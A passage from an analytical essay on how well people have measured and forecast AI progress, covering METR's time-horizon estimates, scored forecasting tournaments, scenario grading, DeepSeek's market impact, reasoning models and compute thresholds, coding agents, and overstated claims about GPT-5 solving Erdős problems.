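His more important claim is that the gap is widening, since OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict. A constant 33-fold gap would only push the forecast dates back by about 20 months, because 33-fold is about five doublings at four months each. A widening gap would mean the forecasts also have the wrong growth rate, and the delay would get longer each year.

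Company data can hide progress because researchers choose which tasks to give an AI system, and they choose differently as it improves. METR warns that evidence from actual use typically suffers from such selection effects. Suppose that in June researchers delegate only routine one-hour jobs, and the system completes 60% of them. By October a better model could complete 90% of those jobs, but staff now also ask it to track down obscure faults and work on half-formed ideas, so its success rate on one-hour tasks stays at 60%. Naam's adjustment for ambiguous requests covers part of this problem, but not a shift from easy tasks to hard ones.

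A benchmark avoids the shift because its tasks stay the same, which makes it better for comparing this year's models with last year's. However, it leaves out much of the messiness of real work. The OpenAI and Google data are better evidence of whether a company could leave a model to do a week's research unsupervised, because they come from that kind of work.

METR's estimate of a doubling is also compatible with AI doing short tasks. Anthropic told METR that AI speeds up its research mainly by assisting people, not by working fully autonomously. A researcher who hands over thirty ten-minute tasks a day gets five hours of work from AI, even if nobody would trust it with a whole project.

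Firms outside the AI industry provide another kind of evidence. Anthropic's economists held 66 interviews at 58 American companies about some 300 uses of AI, according to Inc. Russia. In 55% of these uses the company did more or better work, and in 19% there was no tangible benefit yet. Sometimes checking the output took up all the time saved. At one company, reviewing a claim needed only two minutes after automation, but staff spent more than ten, partly because they feared losing their jobs.

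All 58 companies were Anthropic's customers, and the results come mostly from interviews rather than financial accounts, so the 55% is probably too high for firms in general. The reported obstacles are more believable, because a company that sells AI has little reason to invent them.

Revenue is harder to exaggerate than productivity, but it can still be misleading. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But the combined rate would rise even if neither OpenAI nor Anthropic grew any faster than before, because OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so Anthropic made up a growing share of the total.

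### Who gains if the figure is believed

In the same month as METR's report, Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that could be the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors may pay more for a company that improves its products twice as fast as it used to, so Anthropic could benefit from reporting a high figure. In June, Tom's Hardware had raised the same concern about Anthropic's figures, which were unaudited and came out days after the company filed to go public. A high figure also supports chief executive Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down.

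But Anthropic also had reasons to prefer a low figure. Its safety rules include an early warning threshold for automated research, and METR considered it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the company's models had already crossed it in July. METR also found that the public risk report understated the acceleration overall. Anyone who assumed that a company about to sell shares always exaggerates would have corrected the August figure in the wrong direction.

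METR has interests too. It accepts no payment for its assessments, but METR's *Featured Research* acknowledges that AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that depends on a company's permission may hesitate to offend it. A group that studies the dangers of AI also gets more attention when it reports rapid progress, so METR, like Anthropic, faces conflicting pressures.

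Analysts need to worry less about selective publication with Naam's data than with a new record, because OpenAI and Google had little to gain by publishing that their models reach 80% success only on tasks of a few minutes. They also have less reason to worry about OpenAI's perplexity figures, which gave competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis of how fast it is progressing. If that analysis uses the same index and internal records as METR's estimate, it will add little, however detailed. A second outside team that analysed the unredacted data without seeing METR's conclusions would be a much better check.

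## What scored forecasts about AI show

Once a forecast's outcome is known, anyone can check whether the forecaster gave AI developments the right weight. Several groups have published AI forecasts since 2022 whose outcomes are now known. Most underestimated AI's benchmark scores, though some of the boldest overestimated progress. There is much less evidence on how well forecasters predict AI's economic effects.

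### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts, including specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the tournament's four stages and its incentives, which were both for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

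By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, these are the probabilities that participants had given to what AI systems went on to achieve:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
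| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI by about 65 to 1. But all four depend on the same general improvement in language models, so together they may be little stronger as evidence than a single result. The experts' average probability was 24.6% and the superforecasters' was 9.7%, a ratio of only 2.5 to 1.

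Part of the superforecasters' error came from missing the news that a model called Minerva had raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% in July 2022. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) points out that in the tournament's first stage, at about that time, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the record would be above 55% in 2024. It reached 69.6% by June 2023. He suggests that the AI experts may have done better simply because they heard about Minerva in time.

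Expecting rapid progress made forecasts less accurate on the climate questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts' median forecast was $3.50 and the superforecasters' was $4.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while the experts forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The climate experts and AI experts were different people, but both groups expected technology to advance faster than the superforecasters did, which turned out to be right for AI but wrong for climate. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

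Individual forecasters also failed to beat two mechanical forecasts, one that nothing would change and one that current trends would continue. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat the forecast that trends would continue.

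### The expert panel

The institute's current project is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025 and is due to run until 2028. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts. According to the project's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, 76 of them are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry, 68 are economists and 119 work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part. For many questions, participants give a range as well as a median, and they explain their reasoning. About half the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from disagreement between them, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

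Even the institute misread one of its own questions. Experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that "rapid" best described events, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Someone certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and someone only guessing would both answer 23%, so the answers don't give a probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers pointed this out.

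AI progress quickly outpaced some of the panel's forecasts. In November and December 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

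The forecast was clearly too low, but the test was small. One reader commented that it had only 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that the four leading models before it had solved three between them. Solving two more problems is weak evidence that AI as a whole is four years ahead of schedule.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, when the record for METR's 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected the record to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes, already close to both year-end forecasts.

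The median expert expected the same measure to reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings, or about ten months if each doubling takes four months and 17 months if each takes seven. An expert could justify 2030 only by expecting growth to slow a great deal or METR to run out of tasks that can measure it.

The institute counts a commercial system as AGI only if, in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of tasks and costs no more than five times as much as human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the median forecast date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. An expert who gave both median answers would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%,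 half of 80%.

Despite the title of the Forecasting Research Institute's June report, these dates don't show that the panel's timelines moved, because panellists had not answered the question before. They did answer another question twice, rating AI's impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Such small revisions would fit the underreaction psychologists find in the laboratory, but they would also be correct if better scores in programming and mathematics are weak evidence of AI's impact in 2040.

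### Todd's scoring

The broadest claim that people underestimated AI comes from Benjamin Todd, a writer on AGI who also forecasts for LEAP. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did so less, and company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. The table gives some of his evidence:

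| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work that people do with AI, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (AI researchers) | Apparent solution in September 2026, not yet validated |

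He also criticized his own forecasts. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving a problem of that kind by December 2027. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and progress then followed the new one. He also hadn't realized that a rise from 2% to 4% on a hard benchmark can be as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%.

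A METR researcher made a similar compromise in a January 2026 forecast, described in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The forecast was that the 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as the 20th and 80th percentiles. In a year, a five-hour horizon would grow to about 16 hours if it doubled every seven months, and to 40 hours if it doubled every four. In February METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and the researcher raised the year-end guess to more than 100 hours. That is a large revision for a noisy measurement, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, but the researcher also relied on other evidence, such as agents that had written a browser.

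Todd's misses are real, but his choice of questions makes underestimates look more common than they may be. He scored mainly mathematics, programming and revenue, where AI has advanced quickly. Scoring forecasts early also produces too many underestimates, even among unbiased forecasters, because a forecast for the end of 2026 can prove too low in July but cannot prove too high until the year is over. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies, which he thinks may be too high, is still open. The olympiad question in the 2022 tournament has the same problem, because it asked when AI would win a gold medal and would still be open if no system had done so by mid-2025.

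The figure for work is also hard to interpret, because the starting value was later revised. LEAP had shown its panellists a starting value of 2%, from an early version of a study. Murphy and colleagues later replaced this with 4.1%, the midpoint of the study's revised range of 1.6% to 6.6%. A panellist who saw 2% and forecast 4% expected the share to double in about a year. If the study's figures are comparable, the share rose by about 40%, from 4.1% to 5.7%. Panellists would then have underestimated how much people used AI at work but overestimated how fast that use was growing.

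Company leaders are the hardest group to score because they made public statements instead of answering the panel's questions. In January 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted AI that is "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. In December 2024, Elon Musk said it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Neither gave a probability or a way to test the prediction. Todd's rule of thumb is that events the leaders expected within six months took six to 18 months, or up to three times as long. Whether that is only a little too optimistic depends on how much a customer or government had relied on the earlier date.

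### A scenario that ran ahead of events

In April 2025 a research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and then advances to superintelligence, all during 2027. In early 2026 the group followed up with *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compares the pace of progress on each measurable prediction with the pace in the scenario. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted.

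The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. Counting each prediction equally gives a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. The group considers computing power less central than what AI systems can do, so it averaged within categories first and got 0.58 to 0.66. That choice is reasonable, and it made the scenario look worse than equal weighting would have.

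Individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the record on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of one trajectory from the forecasting model behind *AI 2027*, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

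AI's contribution to research speed was behind schedule mainly because the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of the starting point. After METR's trial found that AI tools slowed programmers down, the group decided its figure for early 2025 had been too high. Its estimate for late 2025 was therefore about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. In a reply to a reader, AI Futures Project (2026) accepted that this was arguably too harsh on the scenario, since the contribution had grown during the year.

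By October, Todd was citing a later estimate from the group that events had moved 70% to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. But even 65% of that pace could be faster than most people expected. *AI 2027* described what its writers thought was the single most likely course of events, which was faster than their own median forecasts and faster still than the median LEAP expert's.

### Why the errors differ in direction

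The same people can be too optimistic about one measure and too pessimistic about another. At the start of 2025, 421 people took part in a survey by a group called AI Digest. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results:

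| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.6% |

One reason forecasts miss is that progress on a benchmark is uneven. Scores often start slowly, rise quickly and flatten near the top, so a forecaster who extends a straight line from a low score will usually aim too low. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecasters expected scores to keep rising steeply almost to the ceiling. The models that Epoch AI had run on the test had solved 87% of the problems between them, so a single model would have had to do slightly better than all of them combined to reach 88%.

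Outdated figures explain part of the error on revenue. The survey gave a starting value of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024, but by December the total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting value. The outdated starting value therefore accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than almost anyone expected.

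Some respondents expected job losses and safety fears to cause a surge of public attention to AI that didn't happen. An earlier tournament on Metaculus showed a similar split. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions and found that forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. The forecasts showed no bias when all the questions were pooled.

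Prieto doubts that every measure in the tournament is informative about AI. The questions on computing power included the world's leading supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and short-term counts of papers may depend on conference dates. His result still shows how a forecaster's apparent bias can depend on the mix of questions. Experts have not always underestimated progress, even in what AI can do. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed a survey from six years earlier, in which AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones, and judged their forecasts "just right" overall.

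### From benchmarks to AI as a whole

Forecasters who underestimated benchmark scores may not have underestimated AI's effects. Benchmark questions often resolve within a year or two, while many questions about the economy take much longer, so the early record covers mostly benchmarks. The 2022 tournament's questions on employment and on software's share of American output will not resolve until 2030. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and he reports that there have been none.

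Two studies looked for a link between accuracy on short-term questions and views about the long term. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Among the 421 survey respondents, those who expected human-level machines after 2030 were slightly more accurate about 2025 than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores mean, for example if some of them think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

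Neither study proves that accuracy on short-term questions is useless for judging long-term views. Only a few of the 38 tournament questions concerned AI, and many of the survey respondents held similar opinions, which makes a link between accuracy and long-term views harder to detect. But analysts can't yet use the benchmark record to decide whose timeline to trust. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion among the tournament's participants did not materially change either side's views.

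Revenue is the best evidence that people underestimated more about AI than its test scores. Customers pay for AI because they expect it to be useful, and even the survey's unusually optimistic respondents forecast only about half of what the companies earned. But revenue doesn't show how much customers gained, and a company can pay for AI long before its own output rises.

### What a fair comparison would need

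Ranking superforecasters, researchers and company leaders would require giving them all the same questions on the same day, with the same up-to-date figures. Todd's evidence on mathematics shows why. The researchers who expected a solution around 2054 answered in December 2024. LEAP's experts, surveyed in the second half of 2025, gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI will solve, or substantially assist in solving, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. The experts had seen at least six more months of progress, and their question also counted cases in which AI only helped.

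The organiser would also need to set the list of questions in advance and score each on its due date, including those on adoption. Questions whose answers share a cause, such as questions about several mathematics tests, should count as one group. Interviews like those behind the Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees could help find short-term questions whose answers would change long-term forecasts.

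Forecasters should state probabilities, because a count of hits reveals little about skill. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025. That 48% hit rate would be excellent if the predicted events were unlikely, but poor if they were nearly certain. Forecasts should also be compared with a mechanical extrapolation of a trend, which the organiser has to choose beforehand. In the METR researcher's case, extrapolation could have given 16 hours or 40 hours, depending on the trend chosen.

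LEAP already meets several of these conditions, because experts, superforecasters and the public answer the same questions and the surveys cover adoption as well as benchmarks. It has no comparable forecasts from the chief executives, although 20 of its industry experts work at leading AI companies. One of its first tests on adoption will come in 2027. The median expert expects people to use generative AI in 8% of American work hours that year, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030*. The share was 5.7% at the end of 2025, so it would have to grow by about 18% a year to reach that level.

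## Developments that were missed, noticed late or overrated

Scored forecasts test people only on questions that somebody thought to ask, but case histories can show how analysts handled developments that nobody had asked about. A few remembered cases can't show how often analysts go wrong, but researchers can collect quantitative evidence on one suspected cause of neglect, the sheer number of new papers.

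### Large fields and new ideas

In *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Chu and Evans (2021) studied whether new ideas do worse in fields that publish more papers. They expected this for two reasons. Overloaded readers judge a new paper by its relation to papers they already know, so they are less likely to read or cite one that doesn't fit with those papers. And when many new ideas appear at once, they compete for attention, so none gains a following across the field.

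Chu and Evans analyzed 90.6 million papers from 1960 to 2014 and the 1.8 billion citations among them. Their database divides research into 241 subjects, and they compared years when a subject had few new papers with years when it, or another subject, had many. They called a paper disruptive if later work tends to cite it without also citing the papers it built on. The table gives estimates from their fitted trends.

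| Measure | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers in one year and the next | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the most-cited 0.1% | 9 years | Less than a year |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work more than they develop it | 49% | 13% |
| New papers that reach the top 5% for disruption | 8.8% | 0.6% |

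The time to success was shorter, but a new paper in a large field was less likely to reach the top at all. The few that did rose almost at once, and papers that took years to attract readers rarely succeeded.

Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the share of the less-cited half fell from 43.7% to slightly above 20%. Experienced researchers changed their habits as their field grew, so newcomers alone can't explain the shift.

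AI is now larger than any field in the table. Stanford HAI counted about 258,000 AI papers for 2024, although it used a different database and classification method.

Chu and Evans could not vary the size of a field, so they can't rule out other causes. *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses the most obvious one, the field's age. A young field may try many directions until it settles on a productive set of ideas, which then attract more researchers. In that case, age would produce both the growth and the concentration. Field size still had an effect after Chu and Evans allowed for the passage of time.

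The two rows on disruption are the weakest evidence. According to *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation* (2023), reference lists have grown longer, which pushes the index towards zero even if science is as innovative as ever. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) criticises another study that used a similar index. Papers that the database wrongly lists as having no references get the highest possible score, and a fall in their share was enough to produce the decline that study reported. Large fields are mostly recent ones, so both problems could exaggerate the difference between the columns. They don't affect the first two rows, which use only citation counts.

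Citations are also an imperfect measure of attention. A paper from 1976 has been the most cited in molecular biology every year since 1982, though Chu and Evans accept that the field has advanced in that time. The paper describes a way to measure protein, and a researcher can cite a standard method without thinking about it. Analysts also read a great deal that they never cite.

New AI methods may be less likely than new theories to go unnoticed when a field publishes many papers. A blog post about *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021) suggests that tools can still spread fast if a small laboratory can test them, and gives deep learning as an example. A training method that raises benchmark scores will probably find readers however many papers come out that week, but an argument that benchmarks measure the wrong thing doesn't have that advantage.

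In the best-known misjudgements of 2024 and 2025, people misinterpreted facts that were on leading companies' websites or in widely read interviews. The volume of information explains little about these errors.

### Reasoning models and time to think

OpenAI announced o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reported that o1 improved consistently with more reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and with more time to think about each question. Thinking longer uses more inference compute, the computing power needed to run a model after training. Stein-Perlman's short forum post *OpenAI o1* (2024), published the same day, singled out the model's ability to make use of large amounts of inference compute.

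Two months later, The Information and Reuters reported that companies were gaining less from ever larger pre-training runs, in which a model learns to predict text. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that these gains had plateaued. His remark mattered so much because he was a leading advocate of scaling; Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* called him perhaps the most influential one.

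The better interpretation of the reports of a scaling wall was already available. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* noted that The Information had itself described o1 as one way OpenAI hoped to speed up again. *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall*, from the European think tank CFG, replied that pre-training is only one part of developing a model.

Analysts who measured progress by the size of training runs had little reason to be excited about o1, because it used much of its extra computing power only when answering questions. They had not considered that a model might improve this way. They also had reason to doubt o1 because its scores were modest when ARC Prize tested it on its ARC-AGI puzzles, despite the model's large gains in mathematics and programming contests.

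Lawmakers had made the same assumption. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. An American executive order, since rescinded, used a threshold of 10²⁶. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) explains why letting models think longer weakens such rules. He cites an estimate that multiplying inference compute by ten can help as much as multiplying pre-training compute by three to ten, until the gains level off. In his example, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations uses 10,000 times as much inference compute and performs like one trained with 10²⁷.

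That example lies near the middle of the range. At the low end, each tenfold increase in inference is equivalent to only a threefold increase in training, so four tenfold increases would be equivalent to an 81-fold increase in training. The small model would then perform like one trained with about 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

Reasoning models made the EU's training-compute threshold a less reliable guide to capability. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that on some benchmarks they match ordinary models trained with ten times as much compute. On those tests, a reasoning model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ operations would match an ordinary model trained with 2 × 10²⁵, but only the ordinary model would exceed the threshold.

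Many people changed their minds when OpenAI presented o3 in December 2024. The company passed ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle test on which o1 had done only modestly, by spending about $4,500 per question. In January its chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI.

Some of the new enthusiasm for reasoning models may have gone too far. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that more than two thirds of the models' improvement appears to have come from letting them think for longer. Companies could raise the thinking time from nothing to a minute, but there are not enough chips to raise it to ten or a hundred minutes for everyday use. Forecasters who treated the jump of late 2024 as a new trend may therefore have been extrapolating from a one-off gain. Wiblin isn't sure of this argument, because companies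 have so far always found something else to scale up.

The legal consequences have been modest so far. Ord does not want to abandon training-compute thresholds, since the most capable models will probably still be those trained with the most computing power. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), an earlier version of the analysis from February, was more pessimistic about them. European officials can also designate a model because of what it can do, and the code of practice for the AI Act requires developers to take inference compute into account. California has less room to adjust. Its AI safety law, enacted about a year after o1 appeared, still used a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

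### DeepSeek's two reactions

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in the last week of December 2024. In the technical report, its researchers estimated that the final training run cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. They stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The share price of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for AI training, hardly changed.

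On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and let anyone download it. A week later DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store, and Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, in a day.

If DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost alarmed investors, they reacted a month after it was published. Many comparisons at the time were misleading because they set the cost of one training run against American companies' total spending on chips, staff and failed experiments. People who followed training budgets could misread the figure by dismissing it as too small to be true, or by taking it as proof that nobody needed large data centres any more.

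In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that DeepSeek's V3 was the real advance and R1 much less of one. He also argued that V3's cost was roughly in line with how fast the cost of a given level of ability had been falling. Amodei runs a competitor and used the essay to defend limits on chip sales to China, so he had reasons to play down DeepSeek's results. But anyone with price and performance data can test his claim about the trend.

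In January, investors learned from R1 that a company outside the United States could build a capable reasoning model about four months after OpenAI had announced one. The app's popularity showed that the public wanted it. Both facts were bad news for OpenAI's lead, but they were a weaker reason to sell shares in Nvidia, because reasoning models need more computing power for each answer.

The size of the fall suggests roughly how much investors changed their expectations. If they had previously seen no risk that cheap training would halve Nvidia's value, a 17% drop would mean they now put the probability at 34%. That is a very large change for one week, given that the cost figure had been public for a month and it was unclear whether cheaper AI would raise or lower chip sales. Cheaper training reduces the chips needed for each model, but it also makes more uses of AI worth paying for.

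Nvidia's shares had more than recovered by the summer of 2025, so investors who sold on 27 January lost out. This doesn't prove that the sell-off was a mistake, since much else happened in those months. Even so, the lack of reaction in December looks like the worse error for anyone forecasting China's position in AI, while the panic in January looks worse for anyone forecasting demand for chips.

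### Coding agents in late 2025

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that nobody yet used AI agents in place of an employee or intern because "they just don't work" (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). He expected the remaining problems to take about a decade to solve. Roytburg (2025) wrote in Fortune that the interview had sent shockwaves through the technology world.

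The rest of the interview was less dismissive. Karpathy used agents daily and found some of them extremely impressive. He had just spent a little over a month on nanochat, a program of about 8,000 lines that covers every step of building a small chatbot. Agents were not worth using for most of it, because they kept treating his code as conventional when it wasn't, but they helped with routine parts and with a programming language he was still learning.

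Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the following month. In January 2026 Karpathy said that in November he had still written about 80% of his code by hand and left 20% to agents, but that by December the proportions had reversed, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy as saying in February that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since".

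In late 2025, many commentators were discussing a slowdown. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025), a newsletter issue from the week before Christmas, contrasted this with METR's figures. The best 50% time horizon had risen from 41 minutes for o1 to 2 hours 53 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a fourfold increase in about a year. METR replaced its set of tasks the following January, so these figures don't match its later ones. The comparison did not yet include METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5.

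Transformer's explanation was that most people were looking at chatbots, which already answered everyday questions so well that a better model made no visible difference to the average user. Coding agents had improved a great deal, but few journalists or policymakers used them. A person's own questions can become saturated just as a benchmark can, so someone who asks each new model which film to watch may conclude that progress has stopped.

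Some who did notice were reluctant to say so. Transformer quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who joked that it was not "current-vibe-compliant" to describe Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's coding tool, as AGI. One would expect this reluctance from Yudkowsky's account of the students in the smoky room.

In an episode recorded on 29 January 2026, Wiblin distinguishes two groups that are often lumped together in talk of a "slowdown". One group believed that AI had more or less stopped improving and was useless anyway. He rejects this outright, partly because the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen faster since April 2024. The other group had pushed its timelines back by a couple of years for technical reasons. Training on mathematics and programming had not taught models to book a flight or organise an event, and long reasoning was expensive, with an hour of an agent's work sometimes costing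 about as much as an hour of a software engineer's.

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was in the second group. He wrote on 2 December that companies were training models separately to use a web browser or to build financial models in Excel, and that this would make little sense if the models were close to learning as people do.

Better coding agents don't refute that argument. Wiblin notes that Anthropic had trained its models specifically for autonomous work, so their success was not evidence that reasoning skills had spread to other tasks on their own. He also gave reasons why progress in 2026 might be slower than in 2025, but METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 a few weeks later, though very uncertain, showed no sign of a slowdown.

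Karpathy was hardly late, since he described the agents he had in October and changed his account within about three months as new ones arrived. Anyone who still cited the October interview in January as a description of current agents was out of date. The Decoder exaggerated the reversal by saying in its headline that he had called agents "useless".

Karpathy is only one programmer, and a very skilled one. METR's trial had shown that developers can misjudge whether AI saves them time, and people whose agents fail may be less inclined to write about it. But Karpathy mainly reported a change in how he worked, which is easier to observe in oneself than time saved. He said the main benefit was being able to take on projects he would otherwise have skipped. He also warned that agents make subtle conceptual errors and may write 1,000 lines of code where 100 would do.

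Programmers disagree about when the change happened. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, puts it in November and thinks the Christmas break reinforced it, because people too busy to experiment at work had two weeks to try the new models. If he is right, free time did as much as evidence to change people's minds.

Nobody has measured the effects of the delay. Some forecasters had to make large corrections. One METR researcher made a forecast of time horizons in January and soon raised it more than fourfold. The greater concern in Transformer was that governments can't prepare for a change they haven't noticed. Karpathy guessed that more than 10 per cent of engineers were going through the same shift as he was, but that only a few per cent of the public knew about it.

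### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks on a website. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them and made progress on eleven more.

The claim had become stronger with each retelling. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* describes a modest first post by the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck. The mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had dealt with ten problems "listed as open". Weil called them "previously unsolved" and said they had been open for decades.

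Bloom objected right away. The Decoder explains that "open" on his site means only that he doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions, and Weil deleted his post.

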